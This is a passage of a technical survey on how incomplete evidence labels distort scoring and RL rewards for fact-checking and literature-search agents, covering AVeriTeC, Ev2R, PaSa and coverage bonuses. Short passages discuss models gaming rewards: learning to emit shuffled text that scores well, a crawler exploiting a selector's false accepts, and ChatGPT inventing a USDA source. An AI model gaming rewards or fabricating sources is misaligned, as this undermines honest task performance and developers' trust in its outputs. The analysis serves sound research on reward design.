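Of the 308 new sets, 280 contained a single sentence. The sample overrepresents difficult claims, so these numbers do not give an error rate for the whole dataset. Like pooling, the method leaves out evidence that no system submitted, and here evidence from low-scoring systems was less likely to reach a volunteer.

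Incomplete evidence can also make the answer label wrong, as it did for the 87 claims that needed a new verdict. "Not enough info" is a judgment about all of Wikipedia, which an annotator cannot check in three minutes. If the annotator overlooks one decisive sentence, an agent that finds it and returns the correct verdict scores 0, and an outcome reward based on the same label would also treat that verdict as wrong.

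### AVeriTeC's questions and answers

FEVER's scoring compares sentences from one version of Wikipedia, so its evidence labels apply only to that version. Thorne and colleagues used the verdicts "supported" and "refuted" instead of "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth considering.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. For each claim, an annotator read the published fact-check and turned its reasoning into questions, 2.6 per claim on average. The annotator then answered the questions using web pages, preferably ones the fact-check linked to, and otherwise Google results dated before the claim. Annotators could not use the fact-check itself as evidence.

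A second annotator then saw only the claim and the question-and-answer pairs and gave a verdict. If the two annotators' verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the team discarded the claim if the verdicts differed again. This procedure tests whether the evidence is sufficient for a verdict, but it does not include a search for other evidence that would also be sufficient.

Because the same fact may appear on many sites, Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared the text of the evidence instead of its address. Their measure, Hungarian METEOR, first scores the similarity of every submitted pair to every reference pair with METEOR, a measure of word overlap. It then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. For n reference pairs,

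$$u = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(s,\, r) \in M} f(s, r)$$

where f is the METEOR score and M is a one-to-one matching of submitted pairs s with reference pairs r. A system can submit up to ten pairs, and extra pairs cost nothing. Its verdict counts only if u is at least 0.25.

### A correct source that scores low

Take an invented claim: "Eastmere closed half of its public libraries between 2010 and 2020." The annotator's evidence refutes it with two pairs:

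- How many public libraries did Eastmere have in 2010? Twelve.
- How many public libraries did Eastmere have in 2020? Nine.

One system finds a council audit and submits the question and answer "What share of its branches did Eastmere shut that decade? A quarter." This is correct and refutes the claim. Another system copies the annotator's wording but relies on an unreliable blog, which lists twelve libraries in 2010 and six in 2020.

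Suppose similarity is the share of words in the reference pair that also appear in the submitted pair, which is a simplified version of METEOR. The audit pair shares only "did" and "Eastmere" with either reference pair, so its similarity is 2/10. The other reference pair has no match, so the total is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1, which is below the cut-off. The blog evidence scores (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95 because only one word differs. The audit is therefore a false negative, since it is a valid alternative source, and the blog is a false positive, since it gets almost full evidence credit with the wrong number. In AVeriTeC, the blog would still score 0 overall because it would lead to the wrong verdict. A training reward that credited evidence separately from the verdict would still reward the blog evidence.

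Real annotators differ in much the same way. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group produce new evidence for 100 claims. For one claim, one annotator gave South Africa's rank in alcohol consumption among African countries, and another gave its average consumption per person. Both could be valid steps towards checking the claim. The second group's questions and answers scored an average of 0.22 against the original evidence, below the cut-off of 0.25 that a system has to reach.

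The baseline system scored 0.21, almost the same as the human annotators, but their low scores often had different causes, which the metric could not distinguish. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues read the low-scoring cases, they found that the annotators had often used different sources or phrased equivalent evidence differently, while the system had more often found the wrong evidence.

### Three ways to score the evidence

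Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, compared three alternatives to word overlap.

A reference-based scorer uses a language model to split the submitted evidence and the reference evidence into separate facts. Recall is the share of reference facts that the submitted evidence supports, and precision is the share of submitted facts that the reference evidence supports. This makes the score depend much less on wording, but a system can still lose credit for using different facts from those in the reference evidence.

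A proxy scorer evaluates the submitted evidence using the correct verdict instead of the reference evidence. A classifier takes the claim and the submitted evidence as input, and the score is the probability it assigns to the correct verdict. Any evidence that leads the classifier to this verdict can score well, whatever facts it contains.

A reference-free scorer uses a language model to split the claim into facts and count how many the submitted evidence supports or refutes. It doesn't use the reference evidence or the correct verdict.

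Ev2R combines the first two methods, giving equal weight to the proxy score and to F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table applies each method to the Eastmere evidence, assuming the classifier assigns "refuted" a probability of 0.9 when given the audit and 0.05 when given the blog.

| Evidence | Word overlap | Reference-based recall | Proxy | Reference-free | Ev2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
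| Council audit (valid) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Blog (wrong number) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.275 |

The audit does not include the number of libraries in either year, so its recall is 0 even with a perfect language model. The proxy score makes up for this in the combined result. The reference-free scorer gives both sources full credit because each addresses the claim.

A similar problem arose with a real submission that checked the claim that Nigeria is the fifth-largest recipient of money sent home by its citizens abroad. The reference evidence ranks Nigeria seventh, and the system found a source that ranks it sixth. Both refute the claim, but the reference-based scorer treated the difference in rank as a mismatch.

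The proxy scorer can also give a low score to accurate evidence. One system checked a claim that Scotland spends more per head on health than the rest of the UK, and found supporting figures for 2013/14. The reference figures put Northern Ireland and Wales ahead of Scotland, so the classifier's verdict differed from the reference verdict and the system scored low. The system's figures may have been right for their year, so the mismatch is partly a problem of dates, as it is with a stale label.

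### Agreement with human ratings

Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos tested the scorers against 278 human ratings of evidence submitted to AVeriTeC's 2024 competition. Raters judged how much of the reference evidence the submission covered, how relevant it was to the claim, and which verdict it supported. The table shows each scorer's rank correlation with these judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement in order and 0 is no relationship. The language model was GPT-4o.

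| Scorer | Coverage of the reference | Relevance to the claim | Same verdict as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian METEOR | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Reference-free | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Reference-based recall | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Proxy | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Ev2R (combined) | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Hungarian METEOR barely correlated with the human ratings. The other scorers all did better, but none had a correlation above 0.5. Raters also disagreed among themselves, which limits how closely any scorer can match them.

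The coverage column is weak evidence of whether a scorer recognises valid alternative sources, because the raters themselves were comparing the submission with the reference. A rater following the instructions would give the Eastmere audit a low mark for coverage. The verdict column is more informative, and the proxy and combined scorers do better on it. However, the classifier had trained on AVeriTeC's training claims, so its agreement might be weaker on unfamiliar subjects.

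The reference-free scorer did well on FEVER, with a correlation of 0.46 for verdict agreement, but its correlation on VitaminC was only 0.01. VitaminC pairs nearly identical passages that lead to opposite verdicts, and a scorer that gives the same credit for supporting a claim as for refuting it cannot distinguish them.

### What the 2025 competition adopted

For AVeriTeC's 2025 competition, the organisers replaced Hungarian METEOR with the reference-based part of Ev2R. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) explains that the old measure was too sensitive to wording and penalised valid alternative evidence. The organisers used only recall, so that systems would not lose points for including background information that the annotators had left out. A verdict now counted if recall was above 0.5, and the calculation included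 only a system's first ten questions.

The new measure mostly helps when a system's evidence states the same facts as the gold evidence in different words. It helps less when the facts themselves differ, because the organisers did not adopt the proxy score, the part of Ev2R meant for such cases. They may have seen less need for it because the competition already required the correct verdict. But that requirement can only remove credit. It cannot give credit to a system whose valid evidence has low recall against the gold evidence, so the Eastmere audit would still fail.

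Human raters again checked a sample of the submissions. They rated 157 of 198 pieces of evidence (79%) as mostly or very relevant to the claim, but found that 82 (41%) covered very little or none of the reference evidence. At least 41 pieces were therefore relevant despite covering little or none of the reference. Not all of these are necessarily valid alternatives, since relevant evidence can be insufficient for a verdict, but they show how often comparison with a single reference could miss valid evidence.

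The new score correlated at about 0.40 with human ratings of coverage and 0.24 with ratings of relevance, while the previous year's score had correlations close to zero with both. The new score still misjudged some submissions. One scored high because its wording resembled the reference, although its numbers contradicted the reference. Another received the highest human rating in every category but scored low, apparently because its answers differed from the reference in length and wording.

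The problem is probably worse on the open web than in the competition. Systems in the competition searched a prepared store of about 1,000 web addresses per claim. The organisers had added all the gold documents to this store, so none were unreachable. They had also filled it partly by searching for the gold questions and answers, which made pages similar to the reference evidence easier to find than in an ordinary search.

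### Using these scores as training rewards

FEVER's use of alternative evidence sets would carry over well to training. To keep partial credit, a developer could measure coverage separately for each set and reward the agent for its best one:

$$\text{reward} = \max_j \frac{|R \cap E_j|}{|E_j|}$$

The grouping matters when a developer adds newly discovered evidence. Suppose either of two sentences is enough to settle a claim. An agent that finds one of them receives a reward of 1 under this formula, but it would receive only 0.5 if the developer had put both sentences in a single list and rewarded the share found. Adding valid evidence to an ungrouped list can therefore lower the reward for an agent that has already found enough. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest using the best-matching set in the same way for AVeriTeC, if annotators supply more than one line of questioning per claim.

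Judging unlisted evidence after the fact is harder to transfer to training. In a competition, each team submits a fixed set of results, and volunteers can judge a sample. During training, 4,000 questions with eight rollouts each produce 32,000 rollouts per pass, and the agent's searches change as it learns. People could judge a sample to estimate the error rate or to test an LLM relevance judge, but they could not label every new document in time for the update.

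In the 2025 competition, human ratings of coverage put the teams in roughly the same order as the official scores, but the two correlated at only about 0.40 on individual pieces of evidence. As with TREC's pools, a score can therefore be accurate enough to rank systems but too inaccurate to compare rollouts for a single question.

Training can also exploit weaknesses in a scorer that rarely matter in evaluation. When Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos shuffled all the words in the evidence, making it incomprehensible, reference-based recall fell by only 6%. Few competitors would submit such text, but reinforcement learning could teach a model to produce it if it earned a high reward. Developers already respond to the scorer when designing systems by hand. The second-placed team wrote in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) that the change to Ev2R called for more flexible and coherent evidence.

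Systems tested on AVeriTeC write their own answers, and neither the original measure nor Ev2R checks those answers against the cited pages. In an early test without search, ChatGPT correctly judged a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens but invented a statement from the United States Department of Agriculture to support it. An evidence-coverage reward for a search agent normally avoids this problem because it is based on the documents that the search engine returned, which the agent cannot write. A developer who replaces document matching with one of these text scorers would keep that protection only by applying the scorer to the retrieved pages rather than to the agent's account of them.

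## PaSa: citation lists as the answer key for literature search

In literature search, a program can check an agent's results by comparing paper identifiers, so wording matters much less than it did in AVeriTeC. The hard part is compiling a complete list of correct papers. In *PaSa*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) took their lists from the references in published papers, which gave them more than 33,000 training questions without manual labelling. They knew that the lists were incomplete, so they also rewarded the agent for finding unlisted papers that a second model accepted.

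### How citations became questions

The dataset, AutoScholarQuery, draws on papers from five AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. Such papers usually have a "related work" section that describes and cites earlier research. He et al. gave each section to GPT-4o and asked it to guess what questions the researcher might have had in mind, with the cited papers as the answers. They kept only the cited papers available on arXiv, a free online archive of research papers. The median question has two papers listed as answers.

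Three of the authors checked 100 pairs of a question and a listed paper. They approved 94.0% of the questions, and 93.7% of the papers listed for those questions met the requirements. Most of the failures came from inaccurate citations in the source paper. The lists therefore contain few false positives, but the check did not cover missing papers.

This method almost inevitably leaves relevant papers out of the answer lists. The list for a question requesting studies of story generation has only two papers, from 2019 and 2020, because a 2024 paper about evaluating long texts cited those two. A couple of examples were probably enough for that paper, but GPT-4o turned the citations into a request for the whole literature. An agent that finds ten other papers on story generation would get no credit for them.

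### What the lists leave out

He and colleagues also built a separate test set, RealScholarQuery, from 50 questions that AI researchers had typed into a demo of PaSa. They gathered candidate papers by hand and from several search systems, including PaSa itself. Annotators, including computer science professors, then reviewed an average of 76 candidates per question. The final lists have a median of 9 papers and a mean of 15.8.

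PaSa's precision, the share of returned papers that are on the list, is 51.5% on RealScholarQuery but 14.5% on AutoScholarQuery. Much of that gap probably exists because the citation lists omit valid papers, although the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty.

The annotators received $4 per candidate paper, or about $304 per question. At that price, labelling all 33,551 training questions the same way would cost about $10.2 million.

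Researchers also cite papers for reasons other than relevance to a particular question. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) notes that reference lists include foundational papers and credits for software. An LLM judge rated only 51% of human citations as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% of the papers chosen by the best automated rankers. That comparison favours the rankers because they select papers for topical relevance, which is also what the judge measures. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) also found that many citations in related-work sections give context but are not essential. AutoScholarQuery avoids part of this problem because GPT-4o matched each cited paper to a specific question.

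The arXiv filter also favours freely available papers, since it removes those published only in subscription journals. These findings do not show whether citation lists also favour well-known or older papers.

### The crawler and the selector

PaSa consists of two models with 7 billion parameters each. The crawler collects papers in a queue, and the selector decides which of them to return. The crawler has three actions:

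- **Search:** write a query and add the results to the queue. Google supplies the results, restricted to arXiv papers from before the question's date.
- **Expand:** choose a section of the current paper and add every paper cited there.
- **Stop:** move on to the next paper in the queue.

The selector takes the question and a paper's title and abstract as input, then outputs "true" or "false" and a reason. The selector filters the queue at the end, so the crawler can collect many irrelevant papers while searching for relevant ones.

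Without the expand action, PaSa's recall on RealScholarQuery fell from 61.1% to 28.9%. PaSa therefore relies on citations to find papers as well as to score them, and a paper that nobody has cited can enter the queue only through a search.

Citation lists also shape the crawler before reinforcement learning begins. It first learns to imitate 12,989 example sessions, most of which show which sections to expand. The section-expansion examples include every section that cited at least one listed paper and a random 10% of the others.

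### The reward, term by term

Reinforcement learning then rewards each of the crawler's actions separately. For an action a that brings in papers p₁ to pₙ, the reward is

$$r(a) = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(p_i) - c(a)$$

$$I(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p \text{ is new to the queue, and is on the list or accepted by the selector} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each credited paper adds α = 1.5. A listed paper gets this credit even if the selector would reject it, and an unlisted paper gets it if the selector accepts it. A paper already in the queue adds nothing. The cost c(a) is 0.1 for a search or an expansion and 0 for stopping.

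The table applies the reward to four invented searches that return ten papers each.

| Result of the search | Reward from the list alone | Reward with the selector |
|---|---|---|
| One new listed paper; the selector accepts none of the others | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Three valid unlisted papers, all accepted by the selector | −0.1 | 4.4 |
| No valid papers, but the selector wrongly accepts one | −0.1 | 1.4 |
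| One listed paper that is already in the queue | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If the citation list were the only source of reward, finding three valid unlisted papers would score the same as finding nothing. The selector corrects this, but a paper it wrongly accepts gets the same reward as a listed one.

The action cost keeps the crawler from searching indefinitely. When He and colleagues removed it, the average number of actions per question rose from 382 to 1,296, while recall on AutoScholarQuery barely changed (48.3% to 48.5%).

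An action also receives credit for 10% of the reward that a second model estimates each newly added paper will lead to. The crawler can therefore be rewarded for finding an irrelevant paper that cites relevant ones. PaSa is trained with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which compares an action's return with the return that the second model predicted, rather than using group-relative advantages. If missing labels lower the returns for a question whatever the crawler does, the predicted return can fall too, but an action that finds listed papers still has an advantage over one that finds equally good unlisted papers.

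### What the selector's credit added

He et al. trained another crawler without the selector's credit, so that only listed papers earned a reward. The table compares it with the full version and with a crawler trained only by imitation. All three used the selector to filter their final results.

| Crawler training | AutoScholarQuery recall | RealScholarQuery recall | RealScholarQuery precision |
|---|---|---|---|
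| Imitation only | 42.1% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| With reward for listed papers | 44.6% | 51.5% | 54.9% |
| With reward for listed and selector-accepted papers | 48.3% | 61.1% | 51.5% |

On the real questions, training with the citation lists alone raised recall by about ten points, so even very incomplete lists were useful. Adding the selector's credit for unlisted papers raised it by almost ten more. That credit also improved recall on AutoScholarQuery, where only listed papers count, which suggests that it taught the crawler to search better in general.

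Some of the improvement may have come from searching more. Accepting unlisted papers raises the average reward for an action while the penalty for taking it stays the same, which encourages longer searches. In a separate experiment that kept the selector's credit in place, raising α from 0.5 to 2.0 increased the average number of actions from 176 to 786 and the share of listed papers that reached the queue from 72.3% to 80.6%. The ablation did not hold the amount of searching constant, so a larger α might have recovered part of the gain without the selector.

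PaSa still did much better than the other systems on RealScholarQuery. The same two-part design, run on GPT-4o without training, had a recall of 30.8%. When GPT-4o rewrote the question for Google, the first 100 results had a recall of 29.5%. Because PaSa had contributed papers to the candidate pool, the test may underrate later systems that did not.

### Can the crawler learn the selector's mistakes?

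The selector's positive training examples were papers on the citation lists that GPT-4o also accepted, and its negative examples were unlisted papers that GPT-4o rejected. Unlisted papers that GPT-4o accepted were in neither group, so the positive examples included no valid papers missing from the lists, even though the selector has to recognise such papers during the crawler's training. Any unlisted papers that GPT-4o wrongly rejected became negative examples.

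On a test of 200 pairs, the selector accepted 78% of the relevant papers, and 95% of the papers it accepted were relevant. This implies that it wrongly accepted about 4 of the 102 irrelevant papers. But about half of the test papers were relevant, whereas most of the papers in a crawler's queue are not. If 50 papers in a queue of 1,000 were relevant, then at the same error rates the selector would accept about 39 relevant papers and 37 irrelevant ones.

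The reward could encourage the crawler to exploit these errors. Suppose it expands a section that cites 30 new papers, none of them relevant. The reward falls by 0.1 for the action and rises by 1.5 for each paper the selector wrongly accepts, so the expansion increases the reward on average if the selector wrongly accepts more than 1 in 450. In the test, the rate was about 1 in 25. Random references are probably easier to reject than the search results used in the test, but the error rate would have to be far lower for such an expansion to reduce the reward on average.

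He and colleagues limit this risk with a penalty that keeps the crawler close to its behaviour after imitation training. The results show little sign of serious exploitation. Precision on the real questions stayed almost the same as with imitation training alone. It should have fallen well below that level if the crawler had mainly learned to find papers that the selector wrongly accepts.

The selector's credit lowered precision somewhat compared with rewarding only listed papers. For a question with 16 valid papers, the averages in the table correspond to 15.0 returned papers without that credit, 8.2 of them valid, and 19.0 with it, 9.8 of them valid. By this rough calculation, about 40% of the additional papers were valid.

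Wrong rejections are also common. On AutoScholarQuery, the crawler found 79.3% of the listed papers, but only 48.3% remained after the selector filtered the queue. Some of the rejected papers may not have matched the question, although a check in the PaSa paper suggests that most listed papers do. During training, the crawler gets credit for a listed paper even if the selector rejects it, but gets none for a similar unlisted paper that the selector rejects. This difference could particularly affect unlisted papers whose relevance is clear from the full text but not from the abstract.

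### Successors that changed the reward

*PaperScout* (Pan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) removed the citation lists from the reward and relied entirely on PaSa's selector. The selector estimates the probability that each new paper is relevant, and the agent's reward at each step is the sum of the three highest probabilities. New papers with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 would earn 1.9. Each repeated search or expansion subtracts 0.5. The limit of three reduces the incentive to add large batches of papers, but it also means that finding twenty good papers in one step earns no more than finding three.

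The citation lists still influence this reward because the selector learned from them. The same selector filters the agent's final results, so any systematic mistake it makes affects both training and output.

On RealScholarQuery, PaperScout had a recall of 57.4%, compared with 54.1% for PaSa in the same test and 49.7% for PaperScout's base model before reinforcement learning. Because the annotations were incomplete, Pan and colleagues also had three other language models rate each returned paper from 0 to 3. The average rating rose from 2.26 before training to 2.58 after. These models had no part in the reward, so the increase is evidence that the agent learned more than how to exploit the selector's errors.

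*SPAR* (2025) avoids the reward problem by using an untrained system. It reports better results than PaSa, but the comparison in *PaperScout* is less clear. On RealScholarQuery, SPAR's recall was lower than PaSa's (49.6% against 54.1%) and its precision was about the same (41.2% against 41.5%), yet the three language models rated its papers higher on average (2.42 against 2.11). SPAR may have found more valid papers that the annotators never saw. But the ratings also give partial credit to papers that meet only some of a question's conditions, which could explain the difference even if no labels are missing.

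Du, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Recursive Self-Evolving Agentic Literature Retrieval*, used labels from a stronger language model to train the model that scores papers. For each question, the stronger model checked candidate papers against a list of requirements, such as topic, method and publication date. The labels therefore don't depend on what one author happened to cite, but the scorer can learn the stronger model's errors.

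### Successors that changed the labels

Du and colleagues also had experts check candidate papers against such requirements for 244 search tasks in 38 disciplines. A paper had to meet every requirement to count as correct. The candidates came from several search systems, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting lists may still reflect the annotators' expertise and how far they searched.

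*ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) started with research topics instead of published papers. A language model wrote 1,111 questions, and the team collected candidate papers from three search services and from the citations of promising papers. Several language models then judged each candidate. The resulting answer lists average at least 44 papers per question, compared with a median of two in AutoScholarQuery. For 100 questions, PhD researchers also reviewed the answers and searched for missing papers.

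On ScholarQuest, PaperScout found 31.2% of the listed papers in its first 100 results, PaSa 28.0% and SPAR 26.9%. The systems ranked in the same order by recall on RealScholarQuery, so the much longer lists in ScholarQuest lowered the scores without changing the ranking. However, ScholarQuest and PaperScout share several authors, and the two benchmarks differ in their questions as well as their labels.

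Authors can also explain their own citations. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that inspire new research, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to propose why each cited paper was relevant, then asks the citing paper's authors to review these explanations. Their answers can separate papers that shaped the research from those cited only for background, a distinction the reference list does not record.

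*ATTRICITE* (2026) keeps the citation as the only correct answer. Its agent reads a passage with a citation to recover, searches for the source and chooses one paper. It gets the full reward if it chooses the paper that the author cited, and nothing otherwise. The label is complete by definition for that narrow task. But the project uses the task as a proxy for finding a source that supports a statement, and for that purpose another paper that supports the statement equally well is a false negative.

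## Rewards for retrieving the annotated Wikipedia page

PaSa's crawler could earn credit for unlisted papers because a second model judged them. Agents that answer factual questions often train under a narrower rule, in which a program checks whether the agent retrieved the Wikipedia pages or passages listed in the dataset. Three designs from 2026 use such a check but define a match differently, so an agent that retrieves a valid alternative source can lose more reward under one design than under another.

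### Three definitions of a match

Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S3-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that each need two to four facts from Wikipedia. The agent can search up to five times and receives five passages per search. Its reward is the average of exact match and recall:

$$R = \frac{\text{EM} + \text{recall}}{2}$$

Recall is the share of the question's listed documents that the agent retrieved over all its searches. Retrieving an unlisted document does not increase recall. The paper does not specify whether the program compares titles, identifiers or text. The agent searches only MuSiQue's documents, which limits how many alternative sources it can find.

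In *SEEDS*, the agent sees the title and a short preview of five passages per search and chooses which to open. The training program adds a bonus for these choices to exact match. On HotpotQA, it works as follows:

- Opening a passage from a page whose title matches the annotation earns 0.15, once per page.
- Opening another passage that contains the final answer earns nothing and costs nothing.
- Opening any other passage costs 0.05.
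- Leaving a listed page unopened after seeing its preview costs 0.15, but only if the final answer is wrong.

The total bonus must stay between −0.6 and 0.6.

Matching titles lets the agent earn credit for intermediate pages, which often do not contain the final answer. The neutral category spares the agent a penalty for opening alternative sources for the last fact, but not for earlier ones. If an unlisted page establishes an intermediate fact without mentioning the answer, the agent loses 0.05 for opening it, the same as for an irrelevant page. *GRASP* (2026) also matches HotpotQA titles but has no neutral category. Its reward includes precision, the share of pages read that are listed, so reading any unlisted page lowers that part of the reward.

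Title matching can also produce false positives. The collection splits Wikipedia into 100-word passages, and every passage from a page has the same title. An agent can therefore earn the credit by opening the wrong passage of a listed page, and it earns nothing more if it later opens the passage with the needed sentence.

Huang and colleagues match more strictly. For each subquestion, they record the page and paragraph of every required passage and the positions where the subquestion's answer appears. A retrieved passage counts only if it comes from the same page and paragraph and contains the start of at least one recorded mention of the answer. This excludes irrelevant passages from the right page, but also a second paragraph on that page that states the same fact.

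Some subquestions need more than one passage. For example, to find the university that two people both attended, the agent needs a passage about each person. Of the 44,385 subquestions, 8,050 combine facts in this way. The agent gets no credit for such a subquestion if there is a single false negative among its passages.

Huang and colleagues also tested coverage with dependencies, which credits a subquestion only once the agent has earned credit for the subquestions it builds on. A missing label early in a chain therefore lowers the score more. Suppose an agent establishes all three facts in a chain but finds the second in an unlisted source. Plain coverage is 2/3, while coverage with dependencies is 1/3, because the third fact builds on the second and can't earn credit without it. If the first fact came from the unlisted source instead, coverage with dependencies would be 0.

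*Distantly-Supervised Evidence Retrieval Enables Question Answering without Evidence Annotation* (Zhao, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from HotpotQA that shows how the rules differ. The question asks in which state Sang-Wook Cheong works as a materials scientist. The annotation lists the page about Cheong, which names Rutgers University as his employer, and the page "Rutgers University", which gives the university's location as New Jersey. The page "History of Rutgers University", which the annotation does not list, also gives the state.

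The table shows each reward for three rollouts that all answer "New Jersey". It assumes the agent retrieves only the listed paragraphs from the listed pages. The third rollout uses an invented page that names Cheong's employer but not the state.

| Reward | Both listed pages | Cheong's page and "History of Rutgers University" | Invented employer page and "Rutgers University" |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3-R1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
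| SEEDS | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Huang et al., coverage at weight 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Huang et al., coverage with dependencies at weight 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.00 |

All three rollouts have the evidence they need, but none of the rewards gives the second or third full credit.

### When a right answer scores no better than a wrong one

The S3-R1 formula gives a score of 0.5 both to an agent that answers correctly using only unlisted sources (exact match 1, recall 0) and to one that retrieves every listed document but answers wrongly (exact match 0, recall 1).

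The effect on training depends on the other rollouts in the group. In this invented group, two rollouts answer correctly and two do not:

| Rollout | EM | Recall | S3-R1 reward | Advantage from S3-R1 reward | Advantage from EM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, from listed documents | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +1.50 | +0.87 |
| Right, from unlisted documents | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.50 | +0.87 |
| Wrong, with all listed documents | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.87 |
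| Wrong, with all listed documents | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.87 |

The combined reward makes the second rollout less likely, by as much as it does the two wrong answers, whereas an outcome reward would make that rollout more likely. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that a correct rollout can receive a negative advantage when the reward combines correctness with other terms.

The formula has a sound purpose, since the two wrong rollouts in the table deserve some credit for their searches. But the second rollout also deserves credit for its searches, and equal weights let a missing label cancel out a correct answer.

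Giving the evidence a lower weight prevents wrong answers from scoring above right ones. Huang and colleagues add evidence coverage at a weight of 0.25, so a completely correct answer always scores above a completely wrong one. In SEEDS, on a HotpotQA question with two listed pages, a wrong answer scores at most 0.30 and a right answer at least 0.40.

Before choosing a weight for the bonus, Huang and colleagues tried several on 768 saved groups of five rollouts. Using coverage with dependencies, they counted how often the bonus reversed the order of two rollouts with different answer scores. At a weight of 0.25, it reversed 0.57% of these pairs and changed the sign of 1.02% of the nonzero advantages. At a weight of 1, which matches the balance in S3-R1 and in the reward used by Han and colleagues, the figures were 1.99% and 4.62%. Some reversals may be desirable, since the answer score gives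 partial credit for word overlap and can be wrong.

### Four correct answers with different measured coverage

Giving the coverage bonus a small weight protects a correct answer from being penalized for low coverage only when the group also contains worse answers. If every rollout has the same answer score, only the coverage bonus varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small weight.

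Suppose four rollouts all answer a question correctly. The first two retrieve all the listed evidence. The third retrieves half of it and guesses the rest. The fourth finds every fact in valid sources that aren't listed, so its true coverage is 1 but its measured coverage is 0.

| Rollout | Measured coverage | Reward at weight 0.25 | Reward at weight 0.05 | Advantage at either weight | Advantage if the reward used true coverage |
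|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.05 | +0.78 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.05 | +0.78 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.025 | −0.26 | −1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.31 | +0.50 |

At a weight of 0.25, the mean reward is 1.156 and the sample standard deviation is 0.120. The fourth rollout is 0.156 below the mean, which gives an advantage of −1.31. At a weight of 0.05, it is only 0.031 below the mean, but the standard deviation is also five times smaller, at 0.024, so the advantage is the same to three decimal places.

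The missing labels therefore change one rollout's advantage from +0.50 to the most negative in the group. They also weaken the negative advantage of the rollout that guessed, from −1.50 under true coverage to −0.26. An outcome reward would have given all four rollouts an advantage of zero and left the model unchanged.

Huang and colleagues derive this effect algebraically. Let c be the answer score that all the rollouts share, α the weight of the bonus and Iᵢ the coverage of rollout i. The reward is c + αIᵢ. The group's mean is then c + αĪ, where Ī is the mean coverage, and its standard deviation is αs, where s is the standard deviation of coverage. Training programs also add a tiny constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The advantage is

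$$A_i = \frac{\alpha (I_i - \bar{I})}{\alpha s + \varepsilon} = \frac{I_i - \bar{I}}{s + \varepsilon/\alpha}$$

The answer score cancels out, and the weight α appears only in the term ε/α. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.000001. In the example, s is 0.479, so a developer would have to lower α to about 0.000002 to halve the advantages.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) reaches the same result for a different bonus when every response in a group gives the same answer, but finds that the weight generally does not cancel when the answers differ. Adding a fifth rollout to the example, with a wrong answer and no listed evidence, changes the fourth rollout's advantage to +0.14 at a weight of 0.25 and +0.38 at 0.05, compared with +0.45 from the answer score alone. The wrong answer increases the standard deviation so much that the coverage bonus can no longer dominate.

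An incomplete list can therefore do the most damage on questions the agent always answers correctly, which are also those where it has the least left to learn about finding the answer.

### Ways to make the weight count

One option is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. In the four-rollout example, the fourth rollout's advantage would then be −0.156 at a weight of 0.25 and −0.031 at a weight of 0.05. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when the reward was detailed but noisy, and made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), the division also makes updates noisier for questions whose rewards vary little.

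These two analyses concern noise that varies between rollouts, whereas a missing label gives the same wrong result every time the agent finds the unlabeled document. Removing the division makes each wrong update smaller, but averaging over more rollouts would not remove the error.

Another option is to apply the weight after the division. Huang and colleagues do this in their local version, which assigns credit to individual search queries. For each search, they calculate how much new coverage it added, then compare that with searches at the same step in other rollouts for the same question. After standardisation, this gives a local score ℓ. The advantage for each token (a word or part of a word) in the query is

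$$A_{\text{query}} = A_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{L}{|Q|} \cdot \ell$$

Here λ is the weight, L is the length of the whole search command and |Q| is the length of the query inside it. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.05 would make the local credit ten times smaller, because λ multiplies a score that is already standardised.

If each of the four rollouts searched only once, their local scores would be the same +0.78, +0.78, −0.26 and −1.31. With λ at 0.5 and a query that takes up half of the search command, the fourth query would again receive about −1.31, so the local version as Huang and colleagues ran it does not necessarily penalize the query itself any less.

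Local credit penalizes the search query but not the rest of the rollout. The words outside the query keep the outcome advantage, which is zero in this group, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat the search but not less likely to give the right answer. When the bonus is instead part of the total reward, the negative advantage applies to everything the agent wrote, including its reasoning and the correct answer.

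### How often the bonus decides a group

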